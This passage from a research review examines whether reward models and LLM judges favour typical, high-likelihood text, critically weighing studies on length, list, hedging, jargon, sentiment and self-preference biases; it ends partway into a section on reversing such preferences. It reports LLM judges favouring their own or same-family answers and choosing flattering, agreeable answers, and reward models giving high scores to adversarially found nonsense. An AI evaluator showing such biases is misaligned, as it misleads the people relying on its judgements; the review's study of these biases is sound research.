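Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four more preference datasets: OpenAI's TL;DR summaries, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer-v2 and Skywork Preference. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each and used five base models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, to measure how often the preferred answer was also the more likely one. The rate was consistently 54 to 62 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. With 2,500 pairs, the 95 percent margin of error is about 2 points, so even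 the lowest rates are unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the counts do not control for quality. If correct answers are both more probable and more often preferred, the rate will exceed 50 percent even if nobody cares about typicality. Larger base models generally gave higher rates. They may measure typicality better, but they may also be better at assigning high probability to correct answers. The result shows that preference and likelihood are often correlated, but it adds little to the HelpSteer estimates about the cause.

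GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback labels, so the result for that dataset cannot demonstrate a human bias, although Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as evidence about human annotators. AI raters may well have a bias toward typical text too. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity under the judging model and computed how often the judge chose each answer. Most judges tended to choose the answer with lower perplexity, and perplexity affected their choices more than it affected those of human raters. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) found a similar tendency in mathematics, where three language models acting as critics were more likely to call a solution wrong if its perplexity was high.

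Both studies measured perplexity under the judge itself, which is usually low for the judge's own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests that judges favour their own answers for this reason. The results may therefore partly reflect a preference for chatbot style rather than for text that is typical under a base model. Even so, if GPT-4 also favours low-perplexity text, reward models trained on its labels could learn to reward predictable text more than those trained on human ratings do.

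Zhang and colleagues use α mainly to explain mode collapse, the tendency of chatbots to give a narrow range of answers after preference training. A positive α implies that training makes typical answers even more probable. But mode collapse is weak evidence for a positive α, because it has other possible causes. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists typicality bias as one proposed cause, along with sharpening, in which training concentrates a model's probability on answers that were already likely.

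### Word frequency in ten reward models

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) took ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Gemma have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Llama 3 about 128,000. The researchers repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

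They then compared the scores with published counts of words in written and spoken English. In most models, more common words scored higher. But positive words are also more common in English than negative ones, and a positive word is usually a better answer to a question about the best thing ever. The researchers therefore controlled for each word's emotional value in the regression. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, in which more common words scored significantly higher.

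| Word in the question | Without a control for sentiment | With a control for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| best | 10 | 2 |
| greatest | 8 | 5 |
| worst | 7 | 8 |

Controlling for sentiment changes the result most for "best", where much of the apparent preference for common words seems to have been a preference for positive words. Suitable answers for "worst" are negative words, which tend to be rarer, so leaving out sentiment can hide an effect of frequency. The contrast between "best" and "greatest" is harder to explain, because the questions mean almost the same thing and the models' scores for them were highly correlated.

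The counts do not measure the size of the effect, because a model drops out of the count when its estimate is no longer statistically significant, even if the estimate is still positive. If the adjusted regression includes only words with a sentiment rating, it also has far fewer words, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The table therefore shows that the unadjusted result overstates the evidence, but it does not rule out an effect of frequency on answers to "best".

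One-word answers contain no lists, flourishes or long explanations, so a preference for common words cannot be a side effect of a preference for those features. But word frequency is a crude measure of typicality because, unlike a base model's likelihood, it ignores the prompt. For example, "the" is far more common than "freedom" but makes no sense as an answer when the prompt asks for the greatest thing ever. Common words may also be better answers for reasons other than sentiment, such as being familiar to more readers.

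Christian and colleagues compare their result to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things because they have encountered them before. They suggest that the probabilities a base model learned in pretraining may influence the reward model built on it. Their experiment does not distinguish this from the possibility that human raters favoured common words and the reward models learned the preference from them.

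Rare words can score about as well as common ones. A Gemma-based reward model with 2 billion parameters gave "felicity" a score of 4.47, slightly above the 4.34 for "love". It gave 4.22 to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The researchers also used an automatic search to find longer high-scoring answers, many of which were ungrammatical. One of them, which ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", scored 9.68 as an answer to a question about the best thing ever. The search was designed to find extreme scores, so its results are little evidence about ordinary answers, but they show that a reward model can give very improbable text a high score. This is possible even with a positive α, as long as something else about the text earns enough reward.

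### Probabilities inherited from pretraining

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian and colleagues found that the contrast between "success" for Llama-based reward models and "love" for Gemma-based ones extends to agency words, which concern individual goals, and communion words, which concern relationships. Across 54 versions of the question, the differences between the two sets of reward models were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

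To find the source of the difference, the researchers measured how probable 82 nouns were as answers under Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each noun is a single token in both model families. The probabilities had the same pattern as the reward scores, both before and after instruction training. For questions about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed in both the probabilities and the rewards.

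The ten reward models also differed in their training data, so the researchers trained their own. They started from the instruction-trained versions of the same two small models and used identical preference pairs and training settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, then stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. Because the pairs were identical, the remaining gap must come from the starting models.

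More data reduced the gap. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, about 100,000 or more appeared necessary to mitigate it. Even with that amount, reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both of the others. A large gap also remained in two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have helped preserve its original tendencies, but nobody has tested this directly.

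These experiments are stronger evidence of inheritance than the word-frequency results because they change the starting model and hold the preference data fixed. They don't prove that the log-probabilities themselves carry over, since Llama and Gemma also have different internal representations of words, which could produce both the probabilities and the rewards.

The experiments also do not estimate α, because they compare two model families and any preference that both families share cancels out. Llama and Gemma were both trained on large amounts of web text, so mostly the same features presumably make English prose predictable to both. If reward models built on both families raised the score of conventional prose by the same amount, this comparison would not detect it. The experiments do show that traces of the starting model can remain in the scores after preference training on tens of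 thousands of pairs.

Writing style may behave differently from agency and communion. Christian and colleagues state that preference training handles style and tone effectively, although they did not test this. Preference data may contain far more information about style, since almost every pair compares two pieces of writing. If so, training would overwrite inherited stylistic preferences faster, and the raters' choices would matter more than the base model's probabilities.

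### Why people can prefer less human-like text

Some results seem to contradict a preference for typical text. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) used a language model's probabilities to measure how human-like a text sounds and found that people often prefer answers that sound less human. One might expect human-like answers to be typical, since people wrote most of the text that base models learn from.

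The measure, called HumT, compares how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said". GPT-2 supplies the probabilities for the first 300 characters:

HumT = log [P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)] − log P("It said" + text)

"Hello!" has a positive score, because it is more likely to come from a person. A string of computer code has a negative one.

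HumT does not measure how predictable a text is overall, because the text appears in both parts of the formula. Suppose answer A is a thousand times more probable than answer B after each of the three openings. That factor cancels, so both answers have the same HumT score, although A is far more typical. A preference for low HumT is therefore compatible with a preference for high likelihood.

Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in five preference datasets. On average, the preferred answers were 1 to 4 percent less human-like, with the largest gap in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from 75 countries. Greetings in PRISM were an exception. Their preferred answers were 3 percent more human-like on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also used one of the five datasets, UltraFeedback. Its preferred answers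 were more often the likelier ones under base models but also slightly less human-like, so the two tendencies can occur in the same data.

The preferences for less human-like answers and for typical text may have a common source. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbot answers generally had higher HumT scores than ordinary web text, so a preference for less human-like answers is, at least in this respect, a preference for answers closer to the text that base models learn from. But other features of these answers could make them less predictable. Text with a low HumT score tends to have more long words, while text with a high score has more pronouns and auxiliary verbs, which are common and often easy to guess. Without the overall log-likelihood of each answer, we can't tell which effect is larger. A regression with both HumT and log-likelihood as predictors would separate them.

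Much of the preference may also be for better answers. In one of the study's examples, a user asks how old the chatbot is. The chatbot claims to be 30 years old in the rejected answer and explains that it is an AI in the preferred one. In another example, it asks for more context in the rejected answer and solves the problem in the preferred one. The preferred answers sound less human, but they are also more honest or more useful.

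A more controlled comparison found a much weaker preference. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to sound less human and had people compare its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The raters preferred the less human-like answer on 40 percent of prompts and the original on 36 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some who chose the less human-like answers found them more concise and informative, or disliked an AI pretending to have feelings. Others preferred the original model because it was friendlier.

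The same confusion between tone and quality affects RewardBench, from which Christian and colleagues drew their ten reward models. In its section on ordinary chat, the answers marked better are more human-like than those marked worse. In one of its mathematics sets, the word "I" appears in 94 percent of the wrong answers and in almost none of the correct ones. A reward model could therefore score well on that set by penalising "I", without checking the mathematics or responding to how predictable the answers are.

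## Statistical studies of what remains after likelihood is accounted for

The most direct test would regress reward-model scores on named style features, with and without base-model log-likelihood as a covariate. A search of research preprints found no study that does this, although one may exist elsewhere. Among the closest studies, those on reward models leave out either likelihood or named style features, and those that include likelihood in a regression examine LLM judges instead.

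### Reward models and style without a likelihood control

*WorldPM* (2025) relates reward models' choices to style but not to likelihood. For each preference pair, it records which answer has the better stylistic features, which one people chose and which one the model chose. It computes the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Style correlated more strongly with the models' choices than with people's, and its correlation with the models' choices tended to fall as the models and their training sets grew. *WorldPM* concludes that the models rely too much on style, especially early in training.

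Part of this gap could arise even if a model had learned human preferences perfectly, because individual people are inconsistent and a model isn't. Suppose people choose the styled answer in 60 percent of pairs, and only style affects their choice. If the styled answer comes first in half of the pairs, the phi coefficient for people is 0.20. A model that has learned this preference exactly will score the styled answer higher every time, so its phi coefficient is 1. A preference for typical text could widen the gap further if the styled answers are also more probable. The decline with scale doesn't establish the cause of the gap, since a model that learns to recognise other qualities will depend less on style whatever the cause.

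Christian and colleagues leave a full comparison of reward scores with a language model's log-probabilities to future research, but they list the tokens to which Gemma models gave the highest probabilities as one-word answers to their question about the greatest thing ever. Words such as "The" and "A" rank high on many of the lists, presumably because many sentences begin with them. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" are near the top for the base models, but not for the instruction-tuned Gemma models or the reward models. Reward scores therefore aren't just base-model probabilities, but the lists can't show how much reward changes with each unit of log-likelihood.

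### Reward and the likelihood specific to one model

Among studies of reward models, the one by Fein and colleagues comes closest to controlling for likelihood. They tested five reward models. Three, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, are built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth, from the research institute AllenAI, is also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model. The researchers scored 4,800 answers from 24 language models, one chosen and one rejected for each of 2,400 prompts from real users.

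Ten instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families supplied the likelihoods. For each model m, the researchers calculated a relative log-likelihood, where s is the average log-likelihood per byte of the answer given the prompt:

Δs_m = s_m − median of s across the other nine models

The researchers then computed the Spearman correlation between the reward and Δs_m, which compares the ranks of the two quantities instead of their values.

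The subtraction removes the predictability that all ten models share and leaves a model's signature, meaning everything that makes the text easier for that model to predict than for the others. The signature may include frequently used openings or headings. It may also reflect subject matter, because a model trained on more computer code predicts code relatively well. Δs_m combines these into one number, so the test gives no coefficient for any named feature.

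The table shows the correlations for six of the ten language models, and the last row gives the average size of the correlations across all ten. Each column is a reward model, with its starting model in brackets.

| Source of likelihoods | AllenAI (Llama 3.1 8B) | Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
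| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Average size, all ten | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Fein and colleagues summarise the effect as about 1 percent of the variance in reward ranks on average and 4 to 16 percent for individual language models. These figures are the squares of rounded correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The largest correlation is 0.37, which gives just under 14 percent, and only 7 of the 50 correlations reach 0.2 in either direction. Squaring all 50 before averaging gives 1.7 percent instead of 1 percent.

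If Δs_m and reward both roughly follow a bell curve, the answer with the higher Δs_m in a randomly selected pair gets the higher reward about 53 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.10, and about 63 percent of the time at 0.37. The typical effect is small, but the effect for Qwen2.5 7B is not negligible.

Fein and colleagues interpret positive correlations as rewards for a model's style and negative ones as penalties, but the mix of signs is partly a result of how the measure is defined. If the baseline were the mean of the other models, the ten values of Δs_m for any answer would sum to zero, and with the median they still roughly balance. A reward model that favours text resembling Qwen2.5 7B will therefore tend to have negative correlations with some other models, even if it doesn't penalise their style.

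### Does the signature come from the starting model?

The reward models do not seem to have inherited these preferences from their own starting models. If they had, each should correlate most strongly with its own starting model, but all five correlate most strongly with Qwen2.5 7B, which none of them started from. Skywork's 8B Qwen3 model has a correlation of only 0.06 with its own starting model, and the 0.6B version has one of −0.05.

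*RewardBench 2* (2025) found some evidence of inheritance by a different method. It had many reward models rank the same answers, grouped the reward models by base model, and compared each group's ranking of its own base model's answers with other groups' rankings of those answers. Reward models slightly favored their own base model's answers, even when the analysis separated reward models by training data. A general preference for one language model's writing would not produce this result, because every group ranked the same answers.

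The same comparison using the correlations from Fein and colleagues shows almost no difference. The correlation with Llama 3.1 8B averages 0.15 for the two Llama-based reward models and 0.135 for the two Qwen-based ones. Two reward models per group are too few to contradict *RewardBench 2*, but any inherited preference is small here. *RewardBench 2* reports no control for likelihood, so its result could reflect either a model's particular style or the high likelihood a model assigns to its own answers.

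### Unmeasured quality and differences between prompts

The analysis by Fein and colleagues doesn't measure answer quality separately, so its correlations may partly reflect quality rather than style. Qwen2.5 7B correlates positively with all five reward models, while the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B correlates negatively with all five. The two models presumably share many stylistic habits, so a preference for Qwen's style doesn't easily explain the difference. A larger model is probably better at predicting complex but correct text. If so, its Δs_m will be higher for well-informed answers, and a reward model could score those answers higher because they are better.

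Size can't be the whole explanation either, because Gemma 2 9B has negative or near-zero correlations with four of the five reward models. But the test can't determine how much of the 0.37 reflects style and how much reflects quality.

The correlations also pool answers to different prompts, although reward scores are comparable only within a prompt. If a reward model gives higher scores to all answers about programming, and Qwen2.5 7B predicts such answers relatively well, reward and likelihood will correlate even if the reward model scores all answers to the same question equally.

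Another experiment in the same paper shows how large this problem can be. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between reward and length for 64 answers to each of 512 prompts. Its magnitude averaged 0.32 when they pooled all the answers, but only 0.10 within prompts. Pooling may distort the correlation between reward and relative likelihood less, or even hide a stronger one. The researchers could test this by correlating, across prompts, the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected answers with their difference in Δs_m.

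The correlations remained statistically significant when the researchers divided by tokens or characters instead of bytes, used the mean as the baseline, or removed models such as Qwen2.5 7B. These checks suggest that the result doesn't depend on one choice in the calculation, but they don't address quality or differences between prompts.

### Removing a feature from the reward model's hidden state

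Fein and colleagues also propose a correction called mechanistic reward shaping, which needs no retraining. It changes the hidden state that the scoring layer reads. To correct for hedging, for example, the researchers collect the hidden states for answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and for the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, which they scale to a length of 1. They then remove the part of each new hidden state h that lies along this direction:

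corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The scoring layer computes the reward from the corrected state, so it can no longer respond to differences along p.

Before the correction, the five reward models scored a correct answer above a wrong one less often when the hedge was added to the correct answer. The rate fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, with a range of 9.4 to 30.6 points across the models. After the correction, the effect of the hedge ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6 points.

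To test for length bias, the researchers had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The AllenAI reward model scored the short correct solution above a wrong one 81 percent of the time, but the expanded solution only 56 percent of the time. The correction raised the rate for expanded solutions to 76 percent. The older OpenAssistant model had the opposite bias. It scored short correct solutions above wrong ones 50 percent of the time and expanded ones 84 percent of the time, and the correction lowered the rate for expanded solutions to 47 percent. This model could barely distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones to begin with, so removing its length bias left it close to chance.

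The corrections had little effect on general accuracy. The five models averaged 70.1 percent on the RewardBench 2 test set before the corrections, and 69.3 percent with the corrections for length, hedging and the answer's position in a list of options applied together.

These experiments come closer to testing style than the Δs_m correlations do, because they vary specific features, hedging and wordiness, while keeping the answer the same. But nobody measured how the edits changed likelihood. The hedge is a stock phrase, so it may well raise the average log-likelihood per token. If it does, a preference for typical text would have favoured the hedged answers, so the penalty must come from something else. Even then, the penalty may not be for style alone, because a hedge also indicates how reliable the answer is.

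Fein and colleagues report no attempt to reduce the Δs_m correlations with this correction. They argue that a single direction can't capture model style, because the signal is entangled with content and depends on the prompt. To support this, they trained a classifier to detect each bias from the reward model's hidden states, removed the direction it had found, and trained a second classifier. They measured each classifier's performance by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For model style, the AUC was 0.66 to 0.85 for the first classifier and 0.53 to 0.62 for the second.

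These figures don't clearly separate style from the biases that the paper classes as simple. For answer position, the AUC was 0.64 to 0.94 before one direction was removed and 0.51 to 0.54 after. In four of the five reward models, the AUC for style also fell to about 0.54 after this step. A linear correction for model style might therefore work better than the paper suggests, at least in some reward models. However, removing what a classifier can detect doesn't guarantee that the reward will stop correlating with Δs_m.

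### LLM judges and their own answers

The studies that quantify how much of a preference likelihood explains are about LLM judges, and most measure likelihood under the judge itself instead of a base model. They show how controlling for likelihood can change an apparent preference, but their figures aren't estimates for reward models.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) supported the idea that likelihood might account for a judge's bias. The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its own answer and 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight judges.

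Researchers tested whether perplexity explained judges' bias toward their own answers by comparing pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. For four of the six judges in this analysis, win rates at the same perplexity difference were similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers.

The analysis could not include GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because the researchers had no access to its perplexities. The explanation therefore remains untested for that model. The comparison also relies on plotted win rates and gives neither an estimate of the remaining self-preference nor a measure of uncertainty.

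*Rectify Evaluation Preference* treats a solution's perplexity under a critic model as a measure of how far the solution departs from that model's own style. Holding perplexity fixed can therefore remove a preference for the critic's style along with any preference for typical text.

Low-perplexity answers may also be better, but quality alone can't easily explain why most of the judges responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. That difference isn't necessarily bias, though, because people and judges may each notice errors the other misses.

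### Language bias at equal perplexity

In contrast, *Fairness or Fluency?* found that judges still preferred English answers to Chinese ones when perplexity was equal. The study used multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages, and instructed the judges in the prompt to ignore the language of the answers.

This design controls for quality better than most. Each pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, and the researchers analysed pairs in which the English answer was correct separately from pairs in which it was wrong. The translations should carry the same content, so English answers have no systematic advantage in accuracy.

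Preference correlates with the difference in log perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone accounts for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation in preference. The rest includes language bias, the judge's knowledge of the subject, and random variation. The language terms in the study's second regression explained the most additional variation for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

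The Yoruba result may partly reflect poor comprehension. When both answers were in Yoruba or Swahili, two of the judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, performed little better than chance. A judge that can't understand one of two answers may choose the other even if it has no bias against the language. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between languages. Models tend to split words in rarer languages into more tokens, and the later tokens in a word are often easy to predict after the first. An English answer and a Yoruba answer with equal perplexity therefore may not be equally familiar to the judge.

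The preference for English also depended on the language of the question. When the question was in another language, Aya-Expanse-32B still favoured English answers almost always, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured answers in the question's language. For some judges, the language effect may be partly a preference for answers in the same language as the question, which many users would want.

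The study shows that perplexity need not account for all of a preference about how an answer is written. But changing an answer's language alters every word, far more than adding a flourish or a list does, so the study does not show how much of a preference for these smaller stylistic changes would remain after accounting for perplexity.

### Preference for answers from the same model family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete regression of this kind. It tested whether judges favour answers from their own family (a series of models from the same developer), using Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements. No judge evaluated its own answers.

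The difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others mostly reflects the quality of the family's answers. Across the four families, this difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the overall strength of the family's answers. By this measure, the Qwen judge appears strongly biased, with a gap of 0.160, and the Yi judge appears neutral, with a gap of −0.004, but Qwen's answers also won more often with the other judges.

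The researchers therefore compared the judges on the same answers. In the table, support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Family of the answers | Support from the same-family judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 |

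Every model family did better with its own judge, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. All the judges saw the same answers, so any quality they recognise equally cancels out.

The answers were also much more predictable to a judge from the same family. Their average log-probability per token was −0.69 (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for answers from other families. Awuni and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression that controlled for estimated quality, length, general similarity of style, and the identity of the judge and candidate. They refitted it with the likelihood advantage added, which is the candidate's average log-probability under the judge minus the opponent's.

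Controlling for likelihood lowered the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a fall of 61 percent. In an otherwise even comparison, that lowers the same-family answer's chance of winning from 57 percent to 53 percent. The remaining effect is small but statistically significant (p = 0.006). Likelihood had a coefficient of 0.144 per standard deviation.

Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61 percent as the share of the preference that likelihood causes. Adding a predictor to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even if it is unrelated to the other predictors, but the change is usually away from zero, so it can't easily explain a fall. A more serious problem is that models in one family share training methods and habits of phrasing, which make each model's answers more predictable to the others and more likely to be preferred by them. The likelihood term may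 then capture a preference for the family's style as well as for typical text.

Measurement error could have the opposite effect and inflate the remaining preference. The researchers computed likelihood from only the first 400 characters of each answer, which may not represent the rest of a long one. By the earlier reliability calculation, the remaining preference would disappear if the measure's reliability were about 0.61, the explained part (0.183) divided by the total (0.299). This figure is approximate because the calculation assumes a linear regression. The study doesn't report the reliability of its likelihoods or test other cut-offs, so the remaining 39 percent could be partly or wholly an artefact.

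The researchers also collected human judgements to check whether quality explained the preference. On 248 pairs where two annotators agreed, the same-family coefficient was 0.370 without the human label and 0.382 with it, so a large quality difference is unlikely to explain the preference. But the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, and a coarse label of better, worse or tied can't capture small differences. A judge might also be responding to real merits in its own family's answers that other judges and people miss, such as a correct but unusual line of reasoning.

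The control for style is also weak. It measures how similar two texts are in overall meaning and manner, and it did not predict the judges' choices (p = 0.91). Awuni and colleagues note that it doesn't capture surface features such as lists, formatting or hedging. The remaining 39 percent is therefore a preference linked to model family, and these or other features might explain it.

The judges' inconsistency also affects the size of the estimates. In 55 percent of comparisons, the judge chose a different winner when the answers were swapped. The researchers counted these as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any real preference in those pairs. Among pairs with a consistent winner, the average same-family advantage was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. That figure isn't a corrected estimate, because consistent pairs are a selected group in which some judges appear more often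 than others.

Awuni and colleagues propose that a stronger test would vary how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. The equivalent test for style would use a minimal pair and measure the change in likelihood between the two answers.

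## Experiments that change format, length or tone

Several studies have edited the lists, bold type, length or tone of answers and had reward models score both versions, but none measured how the edits changed perplexity under a base model. Any claim that an edit raises or lowers likelihood is therefore an inference from what generally makes text easy or hard to predict.

### Answers rewritten to exaggerate one feature

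Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite an ordinary answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by making it longer, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer. Since GPT-4o produced both, the effects of any accidental smoothing should largely cancel out.

Each of the five features had 100 pairs. Four reward models scored them, two built on Gemma 2 and two on Llama 3, all trained on the Skywork preference data. Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs, whose questions were about language-processing research.

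The table shows how often the exaggerated version won. The last column is an inference, because the study did not measure perplexity.

| Exaggerated feature | Reward models (average) | People | Probable change in average log-likelihood per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | up |
| List structure | 89.5% | about the same | small, direction unclear |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | down |
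| Agreement with the user | below people's rate | about 50% | unclear |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | up |

The human percentages seem to exclude ties and three-way splits, so each is based on 85 to 98 pairs. For length, the margin of error is therefore about 10 points. The reward models' 60.1 percent is clearly above the 33.7 percent for people, but not clearly above half.

These figures show how often one answer scored higher than the other, but not by how much. A reward model that scored every list 0.01 higher would choose lists 100 percent of the time, even though such a small gap would barely affect training. The 89.5 percent for lists therefore shows a consistent preference, but not necessarily a strong one. People chose the lists just as often, so the lists may have made the answers easier to use.

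For the list pairs, the paper's appendix says GPT-4o was told in the second rewrite to remove language that agrees with the user, which is word for word the instruction for the agreement pairs. This is probably a copying error. If GPT-4o did receive that instruction, many of the supposedly plain answers may have kept their lists, and the 89.5 percent would measure something else.

For jargon, the reward models' choices were almost unrelated to people's. If the choices were independent, the models and people would disagree on 48.5 percent of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). They disagreed on over 50 percent.

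Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose the more agreeable answer in the same pairs about 75 to 85 percent of the time, far more often than people or the reward models did. A finding about flattery based on the judges would therefore not have applied to these reward models.

### Which of these preferences could be a taste for typical text

Vague answers are probably more predictable than specific ones. After a question about exercise, "Exercise supports health" is easier for a base model to predict than a sentence naming visceral fat and diabetes risk. A reward model that favoured typical text would therefore favour vague answers, so holding perplexity fixed could remove much of the apparent preference for vagueness.

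Padding an answer should also raise its average log-likelihood, because padding tends to repeat or elaborate on earlier text. But the study's example of a lengthened answer adds facts, including a recommended 30 minutes of daily exercise and a drop in cortisol, a stress hormone. New facts are harder to predict than padding and may also make the answer more useful.

Numbering and parallel phrasing make some tokens in a list easy to predict, but a base model may assign a low probability to a list after a plain question. The predictability of flattery could depend on the age of the base model, because "You're absolutely right to ask" is a stock phrase in recent chatbot text but was probably a rare way to begin an answer in older web text.

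Jargon is the most informative case because it probably lowers likelihood. The reward models still scored the jargon version higher in 47.5 percent of pairs, so in almost half of them something outweighed any preference for typical text. Usefulness is an unlikely explanation, since people usually preferred the plain version. Measuring the total and average log-likelihood of both versions in these 100 pairs would show whether this inference holds.

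### Opposite preferences for the same edit

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made smaller edits. They collected seven chatbots' answers to real users' questions, selected answers that contained a given pattern, and removed only that pattern. This produced 200 pairs of original and edited answers for each of six patterns, including an affirmative opening such as "Sure". The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each of three reward models scored the version with the pattern higher, counting a tie as half a win.

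| Pattern | ArmoRM | FsfairX | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 98 | 95.5 | 77.5 |
| List | 50.5 | 68.5 | 84 |
| Emoji | 55 | 15 | 28 |
| Exclamation mark | 34.5 | 28.5 | 38 |
| Link | 27 | 64.5 | 62 |
| Affirmative opening | 28.5 | 59.5 | 30.5 |

The study did not measure perplexity, but the differences between the reward models still bear on the typicality explanation. All three are built on Llama 3 8B and scored the same pairs, so an edit changes an answer's likelihood under that base model equally for all three. If reward were only α times that log-likelihood, every reward model with a positive α of any size would choose the same answer in every pair, and each row of the table would be constant. Instead, ArmoRM preferred the answer with links in 27% of pairs and FsfairX in 64.5%. With 200 pairs, chance accounts for about 7 points either way, far less than this 37.5-point gap.

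Typicality alone therefore cannot explain these preferences, though it may contribute to some of them. Emoji probably lower likelihood, which would fit the low scores from FsfairX and OffsetBias. The effect of bold type is harder to judge, because the symbols that open a bold phrase are hard to predict but those that close it are easy.

OffsetBias also shows that later training can change such preferences. Its developers made it by training FsfairX further on data designed to remove several other biases. The preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 percent, and the mild preference for an affirmative opening became a dislike. The base model, and therefore its likelihoods, had not changed.

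LLM judges can again differ from reward models. GPT-4 Turbo favoured all six patterns, choosing the version with emoji 86.75 percent of the time.

### Creating and removing a format preference

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested how much biased data a reward model needs to acquire such a preference. They started with up to 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every example that contained bold type or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected one was the same answer without it. Each reward model was trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

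| Share of added pairs | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.70 percent is at most about 500 pairs. Nobody measured perplexity here either, but the design largely compensates for this. The test answers, the starting model and nearly all the training data stayed the same, so a list was just as likely under the base model before the pairs were added as after. The rise from 51 to 77.5 percent must therefore come from the added pairs.

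This is strong evidence that preference data can make a reward model prefer a format for reasons other than typicality, but it does not show that existing reward models acquired their format preferences this way. The two answers in each added pair differed only in format. In ordinary data, an answer with a list differs from the other answer in many other ways, so a reward model would probably need more examples to learn to favor the list itself.

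The training data for the four reward models studied by Bharadwaj and colleagues contain imbalances of this kind. Besides the preference for lists described earlier, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one of the two had it. That imbalance is small, and other differences between the answers may explain it. Across the five features, the exaggerated style had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices on the rewritten pairs, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this to mean that reward models amplify slight patterns in their training data.

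They then tried to reverse the preferences. They took pairs from the training data in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases mixed with ordinary examples. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

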